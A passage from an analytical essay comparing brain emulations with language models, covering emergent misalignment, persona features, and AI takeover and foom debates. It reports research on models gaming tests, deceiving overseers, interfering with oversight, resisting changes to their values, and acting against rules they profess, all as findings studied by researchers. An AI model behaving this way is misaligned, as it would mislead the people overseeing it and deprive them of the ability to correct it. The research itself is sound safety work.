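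The bottleneck moved to review, where the load on each reviewer doubled. The company then automated much of that work too. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. These results support the bottleneck account but also show its weakness as a forecast, because the calculation assumes a fixed set of human tasks and companies have strong reasons to reduce that set. The data in both studies also predate the stronger models of late 2026.

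### Is the gap closing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change.

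Wiblin thinks nobody has a measure that can show whether the gap is growing, and the scores above illustrate the difficulty. In autumn 2025 the best systems succeeded on about 40 percent of GDPval's clean tasks and 2.5 percent of the freelance projects. The latest figures are about 95 and 41 percent. The difference has grown from 37.5 to about 54 percentage points, but the ratio has fallen from 16 to 2.3, so the results can support either view. Changes in graders and equipment make the comparison harder still.

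Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the remaining gaps to close soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a system able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Several simple extrapolations then give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

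Such a system would be all-or-nothing much as an em would, at least for desk work, and the gradual change that the bottleneck calculation predicts would end early. But AI research itself includes messy work, such as choosing which experiments are worth running. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos on past decisions by its own researchers. According to AI judges, the model suggested a better direction in 64 percent of the cases where the researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn, but in only 20 percent of the cases where they thought they had chosen well. Automated researchers would also still need scarce computer chips for their experiments. However, they would not need to match people at every task to speed up work on the tasks that models still do badly.

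## Do models trained on human text inherit human values?

A brain emulation would start with the values of the person scanned. For a language model, "having human values" could mean knowing what people value, acting on that knowledge in familiar situations, or continuing to act on it when the situation is new or doing right requires sacrifice. Most accountants, for example, know that fraud is wrong and never commit it in an ordinary week, but refusing is harder when one false entry would save a failing firm.

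A brain emulation would pass each test about as well as the person it was copied from, because the same brain would be making the choice. A language model could know about human values without passing the other tests. People constantly praise and blame each other in writing, so predicting text requires a great deal of knowledge about values, but this knowledge is as necessary for predicting a villain's speech as a saint's.

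### A side effect of insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, although none of the fine-tuning examples showed it doing any of this. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

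The model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparisons that helped to identify the cause. One set of models was trained on secure answers to the same requests. Another was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set became broadly misaligned, which suggests that flawed code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment and that it mattered whether the answer betrayed the user.

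The effect depends on the model and on how long training lasts. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four families of large models it tested. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill.

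### Traits that arrive together

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's internal features before and after they trained it on bad code or bad advice. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm.

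The same thing happened under reinforcement learning. When a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, the model became broadly misaligned, and its chain of thought sometimes included the phrase "bad boy persona". The reward was a single number, which can't describe a persona, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on a character the model already had. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated similar persona features in open models, and found many stories about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*).

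The persona selection model explains this with the same calculation as in the bird names example. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at one to a million, and a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as an honest one to hide a flaw in each answer. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds by ten, so after six examples they are even. If the user asked for the flaw, an honest programmer is just as likely to supply it, so the odds stay at one to a million no matter how many examples follow.

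Developers can exploit this with inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. Similarly, telling a model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the model still learned to write insecure code. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less.

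If traits come in bundles, developers do not have to teach every virtue separately. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it had nothing to do with programming. But a small fault in the training data can also give a model a whole set of vices, including some the developers never thought to test for.

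Models also sometimes group traits in ways that misrepresent people. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became somewhat misaligned, though we wouldn't expect that of a person with the same taste. A brain emulation's traits would go together because one person had them all, whereas a model may combine traits because they appear together in text or because training happens to connect them.

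Models also adopt traits more readily from some characters than from others. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The Assistant then did the same in 16 percent of conversations with rude users, and never with polite ones. In other experiments, the Assistant copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, and characters from elite universities more than others. A model can therefore learn to retaliate from a human character who resembles the Assistant, even if no story mentions AI.

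### Hidden behind a cue

A method that removes a bad trait from ordinary conversation may leave it in place elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the model the eight standard questions in two ways. In the second, they told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as Python code, a format that resembled the insecure examples.

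| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The comparison in which users requested the insecure code was less clear-cut than it had seemed. When Dubiński and colleagues presented the questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, though GPT-4o hardly changed. Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction also became misaligned again under some harmless instructions, such as one to be truthful.

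People also behave differently in different company, but a decent person does not start praising dictators when asked to write in a particular format. These models had learned more than one character, and small details of the request determined which one they played. So a good score on standard questions shows how a model acts in familiar cases, but is much weaker evidence of how it will act in unfamiliar ones.

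### Stories about machines

Human text also describes AI, often as treacherous. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private notes with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in "making paperclips", the standard example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI. It is very unlikely that anyone trained Claude to want paperclips. The model was supplying what an AI with a secret goal would say in its training text.

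In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such texts affect behaviour. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the content about AI. Each test question described a situation and offered a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one that would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its goals. For two of the models, about 1 percent of the training text consisted of added synthetic documents about AI systems in similar situations. Only some of the test questions had matching documents.

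| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, matching questions | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains plenty of bad examples. The benefit persisted through later training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

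These were small models choosing between two written options, which tests what a model predicts an AI would do more than what it would do itself with real power. The added documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment. But the result shows that models inherit from human text both how people behave and how people expect machines to behave. An em would have read some of the same stories, but it would remember being a person and have less reason to act like the machines in them.

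### Measuring what models prefer

Another way to study a model's values is to ask it to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to name the one it preferred. The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a score to every outcome. Each score is a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, and the chance that the model picks x over y is

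*p*(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

If x averages one point more than y and both spreads are 0.5, the model should pick x about 92 percent of the time. When these scores predict choices the researchers did not use to fit them, the preferences are coherent, whatever their content.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 percent of triplets. Some preferences looked familiar. GPT-4o discounted future money along a curve like the one people tend to follow, and larger models had stronger preferences against gaining power by force. Other preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less likely to accept changes to their values.

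The exchange rates need care. To get them, Mazeika and colleagues described the score of *N* lives from a given country as

score = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

Suppose *a* is the same for two countries. The numbers of lives that the model treats as equal then have the ratio

*N*₁ / *N*₂ = exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁) / *a*)

If *b* differs by 0.5 and *a* is 1, the ratio is 1.6. If *a* is 0.2, because the number of people involved has little effect on the model's choices, the same difference gives a ratio of 12. A ratio of ten to one could therefore come from a strong bias about nationality, or from a slight bias combined with low sensitivity to the number of people. People are often insensitive to numbers too, and fitting this formula to their answers would also produce some alarming exchange rates.

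A forced choice also doesn't measure how much the model will do to get what it picked. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models. They first found rankings as coherent as the earlier ones, which predicted 94 percent of new choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. A panel of AI judges compared pairs of entries without being told which outcome was at stake.

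| First version of the request | Second version | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea to try hard | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Success funds something harmful | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when told to, but the prospect of a preferred outcome made almost no difference to how well they wrote. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence of a motive. But the result is less damning than it sounds, because many of the outcomes were lives saved in one country or another, and a conscientious human translator would also do the same work whichever group benefited. The last row shows that the purpose of the work did matter when that purpose was plainly bad.

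Preferences about the models' own work may be closer to motives. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and they preferred tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write when left to themselves. As in the earlier study, more capable models had more coherent preferences. Avoiding tedium and awkward truths is recognisably human, but these are not the human values that people hope machines will share.

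### Endorsing a rule and breaking it

A model can endorse a value in conversation and still act against it when it has to choose. A controlled experiment shows how training can produce this gap. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a dispatcher chooses crews for trading voyages. They trained a model on many documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, even when the cheapest crew would earn more. Then they gave it 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit pointed to the same crew. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

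The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with cases in which the right answer was the profitable crew rather than the one the charter required. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation, though, it recited the charter as accurately as before and still stated a preference for following rules over making money. Baines and colleagues compare this to a model that Qi and colleagues had trained to seek rewards. That model took destructive actions to earn rewards, but in chat tests it looked no different from the comparison model.

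The size of the change is less surprising given that every example that could distinguish the two motives favoured profit. Maximising profit explained all 8,192 decisions, while following the charter explained only 98 percent. A new employee who saw the boss choose profit whenever it conflicted with the rules would also conclude that profit came first. But the employee would probably stop claiming that the firm put its rules first, or at least know that the claim was false. The model learned what to say about the charter from the documents and how to act from the examples.

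Models also only partly learned to follow charter rules that the examples had never shown. Baines and colleagues trained models on decisions that demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. One model followed the other two rules 19 percent of the time without the documents and 53 percent of the time with them. Reading about the two rules, without seeing examples of them, made the model follow them much more often, but still not reliably.

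People also fail to live by the principles they profess, and a brain emulation of a hypocrite would be a hypocrite. But an emulation's principles would be backed by years of habit, affection and shame, so showing it 164 invoices could not remove them.

### Would more capable systems be ruthless?

Steven Byrnes thinks today's models are a poor guide to later AI systems. He argues that a system that makes plans to maximise a score will lie, cheat or hurt people whenever that raises the score, unless the score penalises it. The system wouldn't have to be cruel to do this, since it would have no reason to care. He expects a superintelligence built this way to be ruthless unless somebody invents a method to prevent it.

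People also plan for results, yet most are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to drives that evolution built into the brain, such as sympathy and a desire for approval from people we admire, which make kindness rewarding in itself. Language models lack those drives, but they imitate people who have them. If he is right that a more powerful system would have to learn mainly from results, it would have neither the drives nor the imitation to keep it from being ruthless.

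Some critics think children absorb decency from the people around them, much as a network absorbs it from text. Byrnes answers that people in every culture know they could lie but mostly choose not to. Something must therefore make honesty attractive to them, and he thinks copying alone cannot do this.

Coding agents provide a more practical objection. Developers train them heavily on results, and an agent that has to make a program pass a test could often succeed by changing the test. Agents sometimes do this, but they usually solve the problem as the user intended. Byrnes can reply that their restraint comes from imitation, which still supplies most of their ability. Developers can also penalise cheating, but only when they detect it. As tasks get harder to check, the reward may increasingly favour an agent that cheats without being caught over one that doesn't cheat.

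Marks and colleagues would expect a human-derived character to last longer than Byrnes does, since adapting an existing character takes less change than building a new agent. Emergent misalignment partly supports this view. Rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers made it take on the character of a stock villain, a type that humans invented. This danger differs from the one Byrnes describes and is probably easier to notice, because villains in stories tend to be open about being villains.

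Two other results fit his view better. OpenAI's researchers trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It did not become a villain, but it deceived people more and interfered more with oversight. Baines and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach another model the dispatch task, with only cases in which the charter and profit agreed, so the reward never favoured profit over the charter. When the model learned from example answers, having read the charter documents made it 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter. When it learned from rewards without writing private notes, the difference was only 8 points, and it mostly chose profit. Versions that did write notes sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the profitable crew. Reinforcement learning did less than example answers to bring out the values the model had read about.

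These experiments are small, and the systems Byrnes has in mind do not exist yet. The experiments suggest that starting from human text gives some protection, but that this protection weakens as training depends more on results and less on examples of good conduct.

### The same questions about ems

An em would have the drives that Byrnes considers essential, but those drives have not made everyone kind. Ordinary people have taken part in massacres, and many rulers with few checks on their power have become crueller. An em that ran a thousand times faster than a person, or commanded a million copies of itself, would have kinds of power nobody has held, so we could not be sure how it would behave even if the person it was copied from had a good record. It would pass the first two tests, because it would know what people value and would have acted well in familiar cases. Whether it would pass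 the third, by acting well in new situations and under strong temptation, is as uncertain as it is for a language model.

In a second post for Econlib (2016), Bryan Caplan argued that employers would choose to copy unusually robot-like people, so in practice ems would differ only modestly from other AI. He thought it silly to speculate about ems' love lives and religion, as Hanson had done.

A simple calculation shows how far selection might go. If employers copied the 300 most productive of 8 billion people, and productivity followed a bell curve, those people would average about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected docility would then be

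shift in docility = correlation with productivity × 5.5

If the correlation were 0.3, the typical em would be about 1.65 standard deviations above average in docility, or more docile than 95 percent of people, which would make the workforce very compliant but hardly robotic. If the most productive people tend to be ambitious and stubborn, the correlation would be negative and ems would be less docile than most of us. Employers could also select for docility directly, by running copies through staged temptations and keeping the ones that obeyed. But an em could guess that it was being tested, a problem AI developers already face.

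Selecting docile people to emulate can only find people who already exist. Even docile ems would still have human brains, with the loyalties and scruples of their originals. Training, by contrast, can push a language model towards combinations of traits that no person has ever had. But a docile em or language model is not necessarily kind, and one that does whatever its owner asks is only as safe as the owner.

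Caplan's other argument is that ems would be more dangerous if selection failed and they remained fully human. They would outnumber biological people, who would own most of the wealth and do none of the work. Ems would also live through many generations of their own during one human generation, and could come to see themselves as a separate people. If the chance of a violent conflict in each em generation is *p*, the chance of at least one in *n* generations is

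1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a thousand times human speed, a 25-year generation of ems lasts about nine days, so a thousand of them fit into one human generation. Over that time, a risk of 0.1 percent per em generation compounds to 63 percent, and a risk of 0.01 percent compounds to about 10 percent. This calculation assumes that the risk is independent and equal in each generation. Caplan expected the risk to rise as ems grew apart from people, but a long peace could also give both sides laws and habits that made conflict less likely.

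## Do human-derived minds make AI progress spread or stay local?

A badly behaved AI system would do less harm if many other systems could match it than if it had left them all behind. Which is more likely depends on locality, the degree to which gains in AI ability stay within one project. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about locality in 2008, though both thought machine intelligence would make the economy grow much faster.

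Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a jump lasting weeks or hours, after which one system could quickly produce technology that would take people decades. He expected the jump to stay local because AI projects could not easily use each other's progress. Every project in 2008 had its own design, and even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts from experience, so their thoughts would in effect be "written in a different language". An AI that improved its own code would keep the benefit and use it to make the next improvement.

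Hanson expected AI designs to converge, because new technologies usually start in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on one that later looks obvious. Some early cars, for example, ran on steam. Once designs converged, developers could trade knowledge and improvements, and the AIs, their owners and the economy around them would all speed up together. A foom has to be fast and local, so rapid progress alone would not prove Yudkowsky right.

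### The 2023 scorecard

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the debate's predictions that had been tested by the time it was written. The table gives the verdicts relevant to locality.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AIs share what they have learned? | Hardly | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Rarely | Usually | Hanson |
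| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| How many insights does human-level AI still need? | About ten, perhaps one or two | Very many small ones | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |
| Does AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Not much, with the right design | Yes | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |
| Which comes first? | AI | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |

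On sharing learned content, the reviewer noted that most developers had settled on neural networks, largely transformers. Engineers could adapt a language model to handle images, or average the weights of two related image generators and get a working mixture. Commenters replied that averaging usually requires networks that began training from the same weights. If one language model was trained on fact X and another on fact Y, nobody can easily merge them into a model that has learned both.

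Later evidence supports that objection. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model developed the same preference, but generally not when the two had different base models. Networks can therefore encode information in ways that other networks don't pick up, much as Yudkowsky expected. But models trained on human text can also express what they have learned in English, and any other language model can learn from that.

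The reviewer argued that an improvement to the transformer would help with speech, images and text alike. One commenter thought this misread Yudkowsky, whose argument was partly about changes an AI makes to itself. The evidence since 2023 mostly supports Hanson's view that improvements *can* transfer. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method, and DeepSeek published a working method of its own four months later.

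Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could use its methods. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, and said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Yudkowsky expected incompatible designs to keep gains local, but companies now keep them local mainly through secrecy.

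Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. The reviewer pointed out that deep learning took off in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than before, and that the computing power used in big training runs then doubled about every six months. One commenter suspected that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. Another observed that a laptop can run a trained language model, and a third replied that such models were much weaker and could not keep learning. Yudkowsky was wrong about how people would build capable AI, but nobody has shown how little computing power the best possible method would need.

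The reviewer favoured Hanson on insights because developers described recent progress as many small changes. A commenter disagreed, since the transformer is a simple idea and GPT-4 seemed to be mostly a larger GPT-3. The reviewer was unsure about accumulated knowledge, because language models had relied on it but AlphaGo Zero had not. One commenter would have given this point to Hanson outright, because the most useful systems imitated experts and mostly made no new knowledge. Models have since proved previously unproved theorems, although they started from human text. Another commenter doubted that Hanson deserved any credit for language models, since he had expected each skill to need its own engineering.

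Yudkowsky's point about ems looks more likely to be right than it did in 2023. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost of mapping one neuron will fall to about $1 by 2030. Even at that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $86 billion.

### How human text helps rivals catch up

Many organisations can collect much of the text used to train a language model, so a company that wants to catch up does not need the leader's cooperation. It can also train its own model on the output of the leader's model, a method called distillation. In March 2023 a Stanford team used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained a small open model on them, all for less than $600. The trained model behaved much like OpenAI's assistant. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found the same year that such imitations copied ChatGPT's style far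 better than its accuracy. But a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning could solve problems that its base model could not, so distillation can pass on more than style.

Some developers go further and publish their models' weights, so that anyone with enough chips can run or retrain them. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that these open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suggested that some of AI's new abilities could have had terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead.

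A lead of a few months can be small or large, depending on the speed of progress. If ability doubles every *d* months and one project is *t* months ahead on the same path, then

leader's ability / follower's ability = 2^(*t*/*d*)

| Time for ability to double | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.01 times | 1.05 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 16 times |
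| 1 month | 8 times | 4,096 times |

A follower can therefore stay exactly three months behind and still fall further behind in ability as progress accelerates.

The leading companies have remained close to one another. Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs that VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November 2026. In early December they announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that he had seen the race as one between OpenAI and Anthropic, because he thought their better internal models would keep them ahead. Google DeepMind's new Gemini models then did very well on benchmarks. He counts this as evidence against the idea that one company can lock in a lead by automating its research, but accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

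Chinese companies share this ambition. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

These examples are evidence against a single runaway project, but having three or four leading companies is still very different from Hanson's picture of a whole economy advancing together.

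### What rivals cannot copy

Training a leading model takes data centres full of advanced chips, which few organisations can afford. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It can restrict these chips because very few factories make them, but no government could keep the text of the public web from a foreign rival. Chip controls widen the gap between countries more than the gap between American companies, which can all buy the same hardware.

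Companies also have data that outsiders lack, such as conversations with their users and the tasks and automatic checks they use for reinforcement learning. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, less of a model's ability comes from text that anyone can collect. Outsiders can still copy some of that ability through distillation, but companies can make this harder. OpenAI, for example, has hidden its reasoning models' raw chains of thought from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

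A rival also cannot distil a model it has no access to. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival needs four more months to copy what it can. The rival will always be at least seven months behind, even if every copy is perfect. During the first three months, only the company that built the model can use it for research.

### The first company with an em

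Ems would have raised the same problem. Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, argued that progress would spread even if one project built the first em, but he based the argument on economics and said little about brains. He imagined a costly race in which most projects fail, until one produces a clearly sane and cooperative em and the news attracts enormous investment to the others. Hanson could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

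The leader then tries to run its em more cheaply, mostly through many small improvements. As soon as the em costs much less than the wages of some profession, the company starts selling copies, because it doesn't want to wait for the revenue even if sales leak secrets. Regulators and customers take months or years to accept the product, which gives rivals time. Hanson allowed that the leader might make many trillions in profit, and that one nation might dominate as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

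A one-year lead would hardly matter at today's rate of growth. But Hanson expected the em economy to double about every month, and at that rate a follower who stayed a year behind would have less than 1/4,000 of the leader's ability. His conclusion therefore depends on leaks and sales closing the gap before growth accelerates that much.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who later held a fellowship at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that the leader could put its own ems to work on improving ems. He called the accumulated research *s*, the project's hardware *h*, and the number of em researchers that each unit of hardware can run *e*. Research then accumulates at the rate

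d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

More research makes ems more efficient, so *e* rises with *s*. To see how much the size of this effect matters, suppose that *e* is proportional to *s*ʳ and that the first doubling of research takes a year.

| *r* | Gain in efficiency when research doubles | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.8 years |
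| 1 | 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 0.7 years | 0.5 years | 0.35 years |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that, by the formula, infinitely many doublings would fit within 3.4 years. Real progress would reach some limit first, but it could advance far before then. With ten times the hardware, every doubling takes a tenth as long. Shulman concluded that steady growth would require a very particular relation between research and efficiency, and that a government could cause an explosion by giving a project much of the nation's computing capacity.

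Hanson answered that a company good at making ems would not necessarily be good at making cheaper ones, since anyone with money can invest in research. Yudkowsky objected that whoever had the cheapest ems would get the cheapest research, and Hanson told him to consider opportunity cost. If an em costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $100 an hour, using it for research costs its owner $100 an hour in lost rent, the same amount a rival would pay to hire it. So the owner has no special advantage in research if rivals can hire the ems too. Shulman replied to Hanson that a company that alone knew how to make cost-effective ems would get a far higher return on research spending than anyone else. It would also have a good reason to wait before selling the technology, because a sale would soon end its monopoly.

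AI companies now sell access to some models and sometimes keep better ones for their own use. Competitors' engineers can often use the models that are sold, as in Hanson's example. Keeping a better model inside the company is closer to the situation Shulman described.

### Copies as a single organism

Hanson had made an exception for a strong world government or a powerful cartel, and Shulman thought ems would make cartels easy to form. He developed the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010), where a superorganism is a group of related ems who are each willing to die for the group's aims.

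Such a group could save an em while it is rested and focused, copy it for each short task, and then delete the copy. It could test thousands of training methods on identical copies and keep only the best result. It could check an em's loyalty in staged situations, then replace each working copy with a fresh one before experience changed its values. Ordinary ems would try to escape deletion, so Shulman expected superorganisms to outcompete them in an unregulated market.

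Shulman also thought a state that used superorganisms might be more willing to go to war. Retaliation that killed 90 percent of the attacker's population would be a catastrophe to ordinary citizens, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies. The same loyalty could also help keep the peace, because two rival states could each contribute trusted copies to joint inspection teams, with every copy able to raise the alarm. Enough of these agreements could produce a singleton, a single authority able to govern the whole world. Shulman therefore thought ems raised the risk of a permanent bad government but lowered the risk of ruinous competition.

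Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* that values are easier to share in small groups, such as a family or firm, than in large ones, such as a nation. Copies that worked on different tasks would learn different things, and nobody would know how to merge them, so an organisation that kept returning to one saved em would lose much of what its copies had learned. He thought contracts and property rights would bring most of the benefits more cheaply. For example, an em could agree before its creation that it would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He accepted that all the workers in one line of work might be copies of a single well-trained em, but saw no reason for that unity to extend to the whole world.

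Companies already run language models much as Shulman imagined for ems, with huge numbers of copies sharing the same weights. Most copies start each session afresh, so they have little chance to diverge. The difficulty Hanson saw in merging is also smaller for networks trained from the same starting weights, since engineers can sometimes combine what the networks have learned by averaging their weights. But copies with the same weights do not necessarily have the same aims. In the insecure-code experiments, changing the format of a question was enough to bring out a different character in the same model. Copies of a language model may therefore be less reliably loyal to one another than copies of a carefully chosen person.

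### Research automated inside one company

The best current evidence for something like Shulman's feedback is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate applies to well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

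Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent more acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems.) In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. Anthropic had said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

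Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November 2026. They say a "superhuman AI researcher" exists once a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. Their full model of AI progress, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold figure, gives a median date of February 2027 for this milestone.

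The alignment researcher Paul Christiano long expected a smoother transition, in which world output would double over four years before it ever doubled in one. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

Tadepalli gives several reasons to doubt the 2027 forecast. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not growth in experimental compute. In one published model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. Anthropic would have good reason to buy more experimental compute if AI were making its researchers more productive.

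He also distrusts researchers' reports of their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold gain would mean that the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers more concretely what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff or 30 percent of its computing power. Tadepalli estimates from this that the newer AI makes labour about 1.3 times as productive and overall progress 10 to 12 percent faster. These figures probably understate AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful for research.

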